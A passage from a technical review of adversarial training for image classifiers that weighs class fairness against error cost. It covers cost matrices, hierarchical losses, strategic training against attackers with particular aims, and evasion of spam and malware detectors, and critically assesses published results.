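| TRADES | 82.38% | 49.52% | 24.50% |
| FRL | 83.47% | 46.09% | 26.40% |
| BAT | 86.46% | 44.90% | 21.90% |
| CFOL | 81.37% | 43.01% | 22.10% |
| WAT | 80.05% | 46.80% | 30.90% |
| CODAT | 80.62% | 46.57% | 32.30% |

Compared with PGD training, the best methods lose little average accuracy under attack. CODAT lowers it by 0.4 points and adds 13.5 to the weakest class, although clean accuracy also falls by 3.2 points. TRADES is a stronger baseline because it improves on PGD training in both the average and the weakest class, without using class weights. Compared with TRADES, CODAT gains 7.8 points on the weakest class and loses 3.0 on average. With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, it gains 5.7 and loses 2.0. The weakest class therefore gains between two and three points for each point of average robust accuracy lost.

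The ranking of the top two methods is less certain, because CODAT beat WAT on the weakest class by 14 pictures out of 1,000, and CODAT's designers ran the comparison.

Results on other datasets are mixed. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CODAT, compared with PGD training, raised the weakest class from 31.93% to 38.55% but lowered the average by one point. On STL-10, which has ten classes and few labelled pictures, the weakest class rose from 5.75% to 13.25%, but the average fell from 33.88% to 29.54%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test pictures per class, the weakest class rose from 1% to 2%, a gain of one picture.

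Zhi and colleagues also propose a single score, the fairness elasticity coefficient, which compares the relative gain in the weakest class with the relative loss in the average. Because it uses relative changes, the score is higher for the one extra correctly classified CIFAR-100 picture (2.81) than for the 13.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 (2.03), so the percentages themselves are a better guide.

### Changing the labels or the targets

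Amerehi and Healy leave the class weights alone and change the labels. During training, they add extra entries to each label to record what has happened to the picture. Their formula is

new label = [(1 − s) × class label, s × label of the change].

With s = 0.03, an attacked stop sign has a target of 0.97 for "stop" and 0.03 for the attack. The aim is for the network to separate the object's identity from the effect of the attack.

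They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, and attacked it with 40-step PGD. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the new labels reduced the average error under attack from 70.32% to 32.70%. The spread across classes narrowed by only 3% under attack, from 15.77 to 15.33 points, and 6% on unaltered pictures, from 17.78 to 16.76.

The large fall in average error is also hard to believe. It implies a robust accuracy of 67.3%, while the best ImageNet network on RobustBench reaches 62.12% against attacks with about half the perturbation budget. That network was tested with AutoAttack, whereas Amerehi and Healy used only PGD, so masked gradients could account for much of the improvement.

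FAIR-TAT, which Medi, Jung and Keuper published in 2024, changes the attack used in training. For a picture of class y, it picks a wrong class t and makes the attack aim for it:

1. Choose t from a probability distribution q(t | y) over the wrong classes.
2. Find the change δ within the budget that minimises L(f(x + δ), t).
3. Adjust the weights to minimise L(f(x + δ), y).

FAIR-TAT chooses target classes according to the confusions the network is currently making, whereas untargeted training leaves the choice of wrong class to the gradient. FAIR-TAT reports a better trade-off between average robustness and fairness across classes than untargeted training. Its distribution q covers source-target pairs, so a designer could in principle make harmful targets more frequent. The published method aims to treat classes equally and does not weight errors by how harmful they are.

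### What equal classes protect

Evening out the classes clearly helps when the attacker can choose which kind of picture to attack. Zhi and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker will look for the weakest class. Average robust accuracy is a poor guide in that situation, because an attacker who submits only cats faces the accuracy for cats. Whatever mix of classes the network meets, its robust accuracy cannot fall below that of the weakest class. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, CODAT raised the weakest class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.80% to 32.30%.

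If every error were equally harmful, this would be a good reason to train for the weakest class. But equal performance across classes does not by itself show that a network is safe. In Amerehi and Healy's experiments, the undefended network performed most equally across classes under attack, with a spread of only 4.71 points, because it misclassified 94.06% of all pictures.

Evening out the classes can increase the harm. The following invented example uses 100 signs of each kind and the costs from the first section.

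| Errors an attacker can cause | Before rebalancing | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 10 as yield, 10 as speed limit | 15 as yield, 20 as speed limit |
| Yield signs | 60 as stop | 40 as stop |
| Speed limit signs | 30 as stop | 35 as stop |
| Average robust accuracy | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Robust accuracy of the weakest class | 40% | 60% |
| Total harm | 260 | 370 |

Rebalancing has raised the total harm by 42%, even though it has succeeded by the usual measures, with the same average and a gain of 20 points for the weakest class. That class was the yield sign, and mistaking it for a stop sign has a harm of only 1. The network now makes fewer of these errors but more errors on stop signs, which are more harmful.

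If the weakest class also happened to be the most dangerous one to get wrong, as melanoma might be in a skin-lesion classifier, a method such as WAT would focus on the right class.

A designer could set the class weights by harm instead of difficulty. This would protect stop signs more than yield signs, but every error on a class would carry the same weight. Reading a yield sign as a speed limit would count the same as reading it as "stop", even though the first has a harm of 6 and the second a harm of 1. GTSRB has 43 classes, so 43 weights would have to cover 1,806 source-target pairs. To treat errors on the same class differently, the loss or the attack must also depend on the wrong answer, for example through a hierarchy of classes or a full cost matrix.

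### Attacks that carry over between robust networks

An attack built on a substitute network works best if the target network shares the substitute's weaknesses, and two recent studies found that adversarial training makes this more likely. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used 36 network designs for ImageNet, each in an undefended and an adversarially trained version. They built untargeted attacks on eight of these networks and tested them on 16 others, using 2,000 pictures. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

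| Networks used to make the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust networks withstood attacks built against undefended networks fairly well, but attacks built against other robust networks usually defeated them. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network they examined relied on the head, body and legs, while the undefended one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disrupts the head and legs is likely to affect any network that uses them.

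The attack budget was 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. Even at 5/255, direct PGD attacks reduced every robust network's accuracy to below 13%, so none had much robustness left to test at 16/255. The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks made on undefended networks with the same budget left 48.09% accuracy.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that budgets of this size exaggerate transfer, since a large enough distortion harms any network. They tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, on 500 pictures that all four classified correctly before the attack. PGD attacks made on one classifier fooled another in 5.8% of cases on average, ranging from 1.4% to 13.6% depending on the pair. Direct attacks on the same classifiers succeeded more often, in 14.2% to 42.0%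 of cases.

Transfer was stronger between robust image encoders, which turn pictures into features. Wang and colleagues placed three of them, one at a time, in a model that answers questions about pictures. Direct attacks succeeded in about 13% to 14% of cases and transferred attacks in 6.0% to 11.8%. Keeping the rest of the model the same isolates the encoder but also gives the attacker more knowledge than usual.

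They also mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps overlapped consistently among robust classifiers, even those with different designs, but hardly at all among undefended ones. The two studies are good evidence that robust classifiers share sensitivities, although the practical danger at small budgets is lower than the first study's figures suggest.

They do not show that robust networks share the same harmful confusions between classes. Both count an attack as transferring if the second network gives any wrong answer, even one far more or less harmful than the first network's. The four CIFAR-10 networks in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* tended to confuse the same classes, but they had the same design and the attacks on them were also untargeted.

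Making a second network give a chosen wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues made targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tried them on three other undefended classifiers, PGD never produced the chosen label. The best of the seven methods they tested, one designed for transfer, produced it in 11.7% of cases, compared with 71.9% for untargeted transfer at the same budget. Robust networks are more alike than undefended ones, and targeted attacks might transfer between them more easily, but finding out whether they share their harmful errors would take a separate targeted test for each harmful pair of classes.

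## Adding a cost matrix to adversarial training

In 2018, Luo and colleagues added a cost matrix to the training loss, so that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign could be penalised more than mistaking it for a yield sign. Some later researchers reduced the matrix to one protected class or a hierarchy of groups, while others kept training unchanged and applied the costs only when the network makes a prediction.

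### A loss that depends on the wrong answer

Luo and colleagues keep cross-entropy and add a term for the cost of the wrong answers:

L = −log p_y + λ × Σ p_j × M_yj.

The sum runs over the wrong classes j. M_yj is the matrix entry for mistaking class y for class j, and λ sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose an attacked stop sign has probabilities of 0.40 for "stop", 0.55 for "yield" and 0.05 for "speed limit". With the costs from the first section, 4 for "yield" and 10 for "speed limit", the sum is 0.55 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.7. If "yield" and "speed limit" swap probabilities, cross-entropy stays at 0.92 but the sum rises to 5.7, so training that includes the sum penalises the more harmful error more heavily.

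The sum multiplies each cost by a probability, so it has little effect on a dangerous error that the training attack never makes likely. If an attack pushes the network towards "yield", the probability of "speed limit" may be only 0.05, and a cost of 10 then adds just 0.5 to the sum. The matrix is therefore likely to work better if some training attacks aim at the dangerous targets.

Luo and colleagues also tried a gap version of the term, which replaces p_j with p_j − p_y, the wrong class's lead over the true class. It improved robustness more, which they attribute to the network learning features unique to each class. Higher effective costs are another possible explanation. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gap version equals the original with the row's total added to every cost in the row, minus a constant. The costs for stop signs total 14, so 4 and 10 effectively become 18 and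 24. The gap version thus penalises every error on a stop sign heavily but distinguishes less between those errors, so it acts more like a class weight than the original term does.

### Choosing the entries

Large entries make the network more robust but lower its clean accuracy, so Luo and colleagues do not simply copy the harms into the matrix. The user gives each source-target pair a weight W_ij and sets a floor for clean accuracy. The aim is then to maximise the weighted average robustness,

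Σ W_ij × R_ij,

where R_ij is the share of attacks from class i to class j that leave the answer at i. The weights should reflect harm, since a guess about which attack the attacker prefers may be wrong. The search for the entries works as follows:

1. Set every entry to 1, except for the zeros for correct answers, and sort the pairs by weight.
2. Train the network and measure its accuracy on unaltered pictures kept out of training.
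3. If the accuracy is above the floor, raise the entry for the gravest attack by a fixed step and train again.
4. Once the accuracy falls below the floor, undo the last step and move to the next pair.

This search is greedy, so defending against the most serious attack can use up all the clean accuracy the user is willing to lose. The weights affect only the order of the pairs, so weights of 0.40 and 0.39 lead to the same search as 0.40 and 0.02. The search also never measures robustness, because Luo and colleagues assume that raising an entry makes the corresponding attack harder.

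The repeated training takes a lot of compute. If each pair has its own entry in the cost matrix, a complete search needs at least one training run per pair, or at least 90 runs on CIFAR-10 and 1,806 on GTSRB.

For users who care most about the weakest pair, Luo and colleagues offer a different search. After each training run, it measures the robustness of every pair and raises the entries for several of the weakest, until clean accuracy reaches the floor. Raising one entry at a time would be slow, because the weakest pair can change after every run. Like the methods that train for the weakest class, this search does not account for harm.

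### The stop-sign test

Luo and colleagues tested the weighted search on GTSRB, with a network that classified 98.8% of unaltered signs correctly. They grouped all misreadings of a stop sign into a single attack and gave it a weight of 0.8. They split the remaining 0.2 equally among all other attacks and allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most one point.

They compared the result with PGD training and two other defences. Input gradient regularisation trains the network so that its output changes smoothly with the pixels, and feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels in the picture. They attacked the networks with FGSM repeated in small steps, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives the share of attacked stop signs that each network still classified correctly.

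| Defence | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.3% | 63.8% | 53.1% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 61.2% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 56.1% | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Cost matrix, PGD training | 80.7% | 84.8% | 76.8% |
| Cost matrix, ensemble training | 87.8% | 86.2% | 82.6% |

The fairest comparison is between PGD training with and without the matrix, which adds 21 to 24 points. Ensemble training with the matrix gains more, but some of that further gain may come from training on all three attacks used in the test. The table has no ensemble-trained network without the matrix to separate the two effects.

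The experiment counts every error on a stop sign as the same attack, so it does not show that the method can distinguish one wrong answer from another. A simple class weight might have worked as well. Luo and colleagues also do not report how robustness changed for the other signs.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment did weight individual pairs. It gave six randomly chosen pairs weights from 0.4 down to 0.02, which together made up 80% of the score. Under PGD, the weighted average robustness was 86.5% for PGD training with the matrix and 68.6% without it. With the search for the weakest pair, that pair's robustness was 65.1%, against 44.6%. These results are better evidence for the matrix, although a single pair accounts for 40% of the weighted score.

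The cost matrix improves robustness much less when the network isn't trained on attacked images. When Luo and colleagues raised one cost in the matrix from 1 to 100 in an otherwise undefended network, robustness to the corresponding attack rose from about 5% to 18%, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

These figures are hard to compare with later work because Luo and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget. Adversarial training at the usual CIFAR-10 budget lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, while their networks lost less than one, so their budget was probably smaller. Their tests also predate AutoAttack, which would probably lower these figures, as it did for almost every defence that Croce and Hein tested. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no re-test or direct successor of the method. Xin and colleagues' 2025 work uses cost matrices for certificates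 instead.

### Protecting a single class

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, avoid the search by using only two costs, 10 for any error into or out of a protected class and 1 for every other error. Like Luo and colleagues, they add the expected cost to cross-entropy.

One of their examples is a network that recognises banknotes, where the large denominations need the most protection. Equal costs in both directions make sense there, because an attacker could profit by making a one-dollar note pass as a hundred. They make less sense for road signs, because if "stop" is the protected class, mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign has the same cost as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

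On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues trained ten small networks, each protecting a different class, and attacked them with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy on the protected class ranged from 21.5% for cats to 61.2% for ships. An undefended network scored between 2.7% and 25.9%, depending on the class.

The results do not include a network with ordinary adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the costs. In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, PGD training with no special protection gave 21.2% for cats and 71.9% for ships under a similar attack, although their network was larger.

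Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy on every protected class to zero. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of masked gradients. The method also failed on CIFAR-100, where they used a ResNet-18 and protected three classes in turn. Under PGD, accuracy was 2.4% on one class and zero on the other two.

### Grouping classes by similarity

Few users could set 1,806 costs by hand. They can reduce the work with a hierarchy, sorting the classes into groups and treating errors across groups as worse than errors within them. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's vision system, where mistaking a pedestrian for a car is far more dangerous than mistaking a car for a bus.

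A hierarchical loss adds the cross-entropy for the group to the cross-entropy for the class. Suppose "stop" and "yield" form one group and "speed limit" another. For the attacked stop sign above, the correct group has a probability of 0.95, so the loss rises only from 0.92 to 0.97. If "yield" and "speed limit" swap probabilities, the correct group's probability falls to 0.45 and the loss is 1.71. Ma and colleagues tried such a loss in adversarial training, but it did no better than ordinary adversarial training at preventing errors across groups.

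Their preferred design uses one network to predict the group and a separate network for each group to predict the class within it. If the first network gives the group "stop or yield" a probability of 0.9 and that group's network gives "stop" 0.8, the final probability of "stop" is the product, 0.72. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five classes, so the design needs 21 networks, each adversarially trained separately.

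To test it, Ma and colleagues ran a targeted PGD attack towards each of the 95 classes outside the true group, stopping as soon as one succeeded. The table compares this with an untargeted attack. Both used 200 steps at 8/255, but the targeted test covered only 1,000 pictures.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Correct group, untargeted attack | No change of group, targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
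| Single network, PGD | 58.62% | 37.02% | 24.0% |
| Single network, PGD with random targets outside the group | 64.74% | 40.84% | 21.0% |
| Split design, PGD | 48.53% | 29.93% | 24.4% |
| Single network, TRADES | 57.12% | 41.27% | 28.8% |
| Split design, TRADES | 46.62% | 32.36% | 28.9% |

With PGD training, the split design protects only four more images out of 1,000 from the targeted attacks than a single network does, and with TRADES only one more. Ma and colleagues describe this improvement as significant, but the split design's clean accuracy is about ten points lower. On this evidence, a single network is the better choice for CIFAR-100.

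The untargeted test overstated the single PGD-trained network's protection against errors across groups by 13 points. It also made training with random targets outside the group look better, although that method did worse than ordinary PGD training under the targeted attacks. This is probably because untargeted attacks tend to move a picture to a similar class.

A hierarchy can have more than two levels. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, use photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. They measure an error's severity by how many levels up the tree the true and predicted species first share a branch. Their defence teaches the network the broadest groups first and then progressively narrower ones, with adversarial training at each stage, rather than adding a penalty for severe errors. Each new class starts with the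 final-layer weights of its parent group.

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this method raised robust accuracy by 1.85 percentage points and lowered severity by 0.17 levels, averaged over several attacks. Clean accuracy also rose, so the method avoids the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. But at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 12.33% to 13.36%, so the network still misclassified about 87% of attacked pictures.

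Jeanneret and colleagues also designed attacks that use the tree. The most severe kind tries to get a picture classified outside its branch. When it succeeded, the errors were 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe than those from PGD, but it succeeded less often. An attacker who aims for severe errors can therefore add far more severity than the training removes.

Distance in such a tree is also an unreliable measure of harm. The edible Caesar's mushroom and the deadly death cap belong to the same genus, so confusing them would count as a mild error.

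Adversarial training may make errors more severe. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) found that the mistakes of an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network were considerably less sensible than those of an undefended one, even on heavily altered pictures. They judged how sensible a mistake was by how closely the predicted and true classes are related in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

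Ma and colleagues' results are mixed. Under attack on CIFAR-100, 39.1% of their PGD-trained network's errors stayed within the correct group, compared with 36.8% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the share was lower for the PGD-trained network, at 75.6% compared with 80.0%. The effect probably depends on the dataset and the perturbation budget, so it is too early to say that adversarial training generally makes errors worse.

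Abreu and colleagues tried to make errors less severe by aiming the training attacks at the five classes most similar to the true one. This alone did not beat the undefended network. On heavily altered pictures, the best results came from splitting each attacked picture's label equally between the true and target classes, then finishing with ordinary training, without attacks. However, their score measures only the severity of errors, not their number, and the ordinary training may undo much of the robustness. Total harm could therefore rise even as the average error becomes milder.

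### Using the costs only for the final answer

A network can also take costs into account without changing its training. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) compute the expected cost of each possible answer and choose the answer with the lowest. To find an answer's expected cost, they multiply the probability of each possible true class by the cost of giving that answer when that class is the true one, then add up the results.

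In the first section, an attack changed the probabilities for a stop sign to about 0.27 for "stop", 0.27 for "yield" and 0.45 for "speed limit". The most likely answer is "speed limit". With the cost matrix from that section, the expected costs are:

- "stop": 0.27 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.2
- "yield": 0.27 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 2.0
- "speed limit": 0.27 × 10 + 0.27 × 6 = 4.3

The network now outputs "stop", so the attack fails. The disadvantage is more false alarms. If the only possible signs were stop and speed limit, the network would output "stop" whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeded one sixth, instead of one half.

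Hartnett and colleagues tested this rule on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They chose 100 of the 1,000 classes at random to treat as "sensitive", meaning dangerous to miss, as a malignant tumour would be. Their cost matrix assigned 200 to labelling a sensitive class as an ordinary one, 5 to the reverse error, 2 to confusing two sensitive classes, and 1 to confusing two ordinary ones.

They also designed an attack aimed at cost, which changes the image to make the lowest expected cost of any answer as high as possible. The attack needs the cost matrix but not the true class. The table shows the results for one network, with ten attack steps and a budget of 16/255.

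| Attack | Most likely answer: accuracy | Most likely answer: average cost | Lowest-cost answer: accuracy | Lowest-cost answer: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random target | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly target | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Aimed at cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

When the network gave its most likely answer, the attack aimed at cost caused fewer errors than the targeted attacks but 65% more harm. A measure that counts all errors equally would rank it as the weakest of the three. Choosing a costly target hardly helped the attacker, probably because these networks had been trained on targeted attacks and usually resisted them. In theory, a targeted attack that always succeeded would cause more harm than the attack aimed at cost. When the network instead chooses the lowest-cost answer, the advantage of the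 attack aimed at cost shrinks as the attacks take more steps.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. An attacker who corrected for the network's slight overconfidence when building the attack raised the average cost from 3.50 to 4.16. When the defender made the same correction, the average cost fell to 3.39, but accuracy also fell, from 55.0% to 46.2%.

The rule would probably help less if the costs were less extreme than in this experiment. A system that ignored the picture and always gave the same sensitive answer would have an average cost of about 4.7, since nine-tenths of the pictures would cost 5 each and most of the rest would cost 2. That is lower than the average cost of choosing the most likely answer, even without an attack. Much of the fall from 13.94 to 3.50 therefore comes from answering cautiously.

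Even so, the rule requires no retraining, and a user can change the costs at any time. It would be a useful baseline for the training methods, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues compared their results with it. They also did not test their networks against an attacker who knows the cost matrix and tries to cause the most harm, so the networks may be less safe than they appear.

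## Training against attackers with particular aims

A cost matrix describes how much each error harms the defender, but an attacker may gain most from different errors. For example, someone selling a used camera online may alter its photograph so that the site's classifier rates it as new, but has no reason to make it look worse. In strategic training, Ehrenberg and colleagues use attackers' aims to choose the attacks a network trains on. Luo and colleagues put costs into the loss, whereas strategic training changes only the inner maximisation.

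### From the attacker's gain to a training objective

The attacker's gains form a table called a utility function. Its entry u(y, j) is what the attacker gains when the network gives the answer j to a picture of class y, with zero for correct answers. The attack on a picture x is the change within the budget that gains the most:

δ_u = argmax over δ in S of u(y, f(x + δ)),

where f stands for the network's answer. A defender who knows u can train on pictures altered in this way. One who doesn't can list the utility functions that seem possible, which Ehrenberg and colleagues call an incentive uncertainty set, U, and train against the worst of them:

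min over θ of max over u in U of E[ L(f_θ(x + δ_u), y) ].

Suppose an attacker gains only from making a stop sign pass as a speed limit sign. If "yield" is the easiest wrong answer, PGD training would mostly push stop signs towards "yield". Strategic training pushes them towards "speed limit", even when the attack falls short, and teaches the network to answer "stop". The network doesn't have to resist changes towards "yield", so it can place the boundary between "stop" and "yield" wherever it best separates unaltered signs. However, the loss still counts every wrong answer equally, including those the attacker did not want.

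Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which U contains every table with entries from 0 to 1:

1. One of these tables has a 1 for every wrong answer. An attacker with this table gains from any error, so the attack is untargeted.
2. Now take any other table in U. If an attacker with that table causes an error on some picture, the budget must allow an error there, so the best untargeted attack also causes one.
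3. No table can therefore produce more errors than the first. The maximum over U is always reached there, and the objective becomes the usual one.

The other extreme is an attacker who gains nothing from any answer and so leaves every picture unaltered. If U contains only this attacker's table, which is all zeros, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Ehrenberg and colleagues also describe this case as an empty set, though strictly a maximum over an empty set is undefined. Adding tables to U can raise the lowest error that training could reach but never lower it, so a defender should leave out implausible attackers.

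### Four kinds of attacker

Most of the experiments use tables of zeros and ones, so each wrong class either is a target or is not. There are four kinds of attacker:

- An attacker with k targets gains from k wrong answers for each true class. On CIFAR-10, nine targets make a full adversary and zero targets mean no attack.
- A same-group attacker gains only from confusions within a group, such as dog to cat. Someone who fears detection might prefer these milder errors.
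- An other-group attacker gains only from confusions between groups, such as dog to truck.
- An attacker with a preference order ranks the classes and gains from any answer ranked above the true one. An employee impersonating a colleague with a higher security clearance is an example. The lowest class can have any target, and nobody attacks the highest.

For a single target, the attack follows the gradient that raises the target's probability. For a set of targets T, it raises the probability of whichever target is currently the most likely:

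max over δ in S of [ max over t in T of p_t(x + δ) ].

For preference orders, the attack also subtracts the highest probability among the classes outside T, which worked better in practice. To stay stable, training replaces the attack with one on a random target 10% of the time in most experiments and 50% of the time for preference orders.

A defender can train against a large uncertainty set without trying every table in it. CIFAR-10 has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, tables with one target per class, but the attack on a cat depends only on the row for cats, so the defender needs to try at most nine targets for each picture. For either kind of group attacker, one attack per picture is enough. For example, a table that rewards every same-group error covers all same-group attackers, by the same argument as for the full set. One pass through CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took 144 seconds for strategic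 training, 85 for adversarial training and 17.5 for ordinary training.

### Accuracy against each attacker

Ehrenberg and colleagues first measured how an adversarially trained ResNet-18 performs against attackers with narrower aims than the full adversary's. All the attacks on CIFAR-10 had a budget of 8/255.

| Attacker | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Gains from any wrong answer | 45.5% |
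| Three targets per class, average | 58.5% |
| One target per class, average | 69.9% |
| No attacker | 79.8% |

An ordinarily trained network classified 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, so preparing for every possible attacker cost 13.3 points when there was none.

Accuracy depended on which classes the attacker targeted, as well as how many. Against single-target attackers it ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, and the lowest figure was below the accuracy against some attackers with three targets. Accuracy tended to be lower when more of the attacker's targets were in the same group as the true class, animals or vehicles (a correlation of −0.84).

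When the defender knew the attacker's single target for each class, strategic training improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points on average, with the largest gains against the weaker attackers. With many targets per class, the gain fell to about 3 points. The next table shows the results when the defender knew only whether the attacker wanted same-group or other-group errors. For GTSRB, the groups are circular signs, which mostly prohibit or require something, and triangular signs, which warn.

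| Dataset and expected attacker | Training | Clean accuracy | Against the expected attacker | Against a full adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same group | Adversarial | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, same group | Strategic | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, other group | Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, other group | Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| GTSRB, same group | Adversarial | 90.9% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
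| GTSRB, same group | Strategic | 92.0% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| GTSRB, other group | Adversarial | 90.9% | 73.0% | 53.9% |
| GTSRB, other group | Strategic | 92.0% | 79.1% | 49.0% |

On CIFAR-10, this ResNet-18 gained clean accuracy only when the defender could ignore same-group errors. Two other network designs gained clean accuracy when trained against either kind of attacker, but gained more when the defender could ignore same-group errors. This makes sense if robustly separating similar classes reduces clean accuracy the most.

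The largest gain, 9.5 points against same-group attackers on GTSRB, is doubtful. Strategic training also did better there against a full adversary, the attacker that adversarial training prepares for. The two networks used different batch sizes in training, because each method worked poorly with the other's. With the same batch size, strategic training gained only 1.6 points against same-group attackers, but still gained 5.4 points against other-group attackers. Its clean accuracy was 87.6%, lower than adversarial training's.

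Gains also shrink when the defender can rule out little. On CIFAR-100, an other-group attacker can choose from 95 of the 99 wrong answers, and strategic training gained 0.6 points. For preference orders on CIFAR-10, the gain was 2.5 points.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained against attackers with one random target per class scored 76.4% under attack but only 53.9% on unaltered pictures. The score under attack looks too high, and the attack may have revealed the correct class. If every cat is pushed towards "dog" and few other classes are, traces of that push suggest that the picture is a cat. An attacker could remove this clue by varying the targets or leaving some pictures unaltered, so the result is poor evidence of robustness. All the tests used 20-step PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower the other scores too.

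### When the assumed aims are wrong

Strategic training gives up some protection against attackers outside the uncertainty set. On CIFAR-10, training against a random single-target attacker raised accuracy against that attacker from 68.6% to 76.6% and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 90.6%. It also lowered accuracy against a full adversary from 45.5% to 30.2%.

A defender can hedge against a wrong assumption about the attacker's aims by training on other single-target aims with probability ε and on the assumed aims otherwise. (Here ε is not the perturbation budget.) When the assumption was right, strategic training still beat adversarial training at ε = 0.8. When it was wrong, hedging helped, but accuracy against the worst alternative attacker stayed below that of adversarial training even at ε = 1.

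Knowing the kind of target reduced this risk in one case, even though the defender had the wrong targets. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained against the single-target attacker that was easiest to resist, one whose targets were in other groups, and tested against the worst attacker of the same kind. At ε of about 0.7, strategic training did slightly better than adversarial training.

Past attacks may reveal an attacker's aims. When single-target attackers attacked an adversarially trained network, the wrong answers alone identified the intended target in 54.2% of cases. Taking the most frequent wrong answer for each class recovered 90% of the targets. A defender who knew the exact change made to each picture could identify every target. But defenders rarely have the original picture, which they need to work out that change, and the next attacker may have a different aim.

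### Spam, malware and intrusion

In spam, malware and intrusion detection, the task determines the attacker's aim, because only the senders of malicious inputs have a reason to alter their inputs. The utility table then has one positive entry, for a malicious input that the model classifies as harmless.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game of this kind nine years before the term "adversarial example" appeared. The attacker gains 20 units when a spam message gets through and loses one unit for each word added to it, so it can add up to 20 innocent words without a net loss. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, so enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones.

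Their defence calculates what the attacker would do. When an innocent-looking message arrives, the filter works out which spam messages an attacker would have turned into exactly that message. It adds the probabilities of those spam messages to the probability that the message is spam. The table gives the results for 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list.

| Filter and messages | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
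|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects the attack, spam with added words | 93 | 0 |

The attack defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the new filter undid the damage. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the new filter reduced the number of missed messages from 408 to 164. These results depend on building the filter with exact values for the attacker's gains and costs, and on the attacker not knowing that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. The filter began to treat words that spammers added in one round as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them in the next, and the filter then stopped treating them as suspicious.

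The spam example also shows that an attacker may want the error that harms the defender less. Dalvi and colleagues counted blocking a legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as harmful as missing a spam message, and the spammer wants the spam to be missed. In malware detection, the attacker usually wants the more harmful error.

A defence that only has to work in one direction can succeed trivially by classifying every input as malicious. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) notes that moving the decision threshold far enough protects the sensitive class against changes of any size, but reduces accuracy on the other class to zero. Any claim of one-directional robustness should therefore include accuracy on harmless inputs.

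In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked a system in actual use, and their results bear on the case for uniform defence below. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested a new detector against attackers who hide Android malware by adding harmless code, just as spammers add innocent words to spam. Suppose a program has one suspicious feature worth 3 and one harmless feature worth −1, and the detector raises an alarm when the total is above zero. The total is 2, but adding three more harmless features lowers it to −1, and the program escapes detection. If the detector uses the largest value instead of the total, the score stays at 3 however many harmless features the attacker adds.

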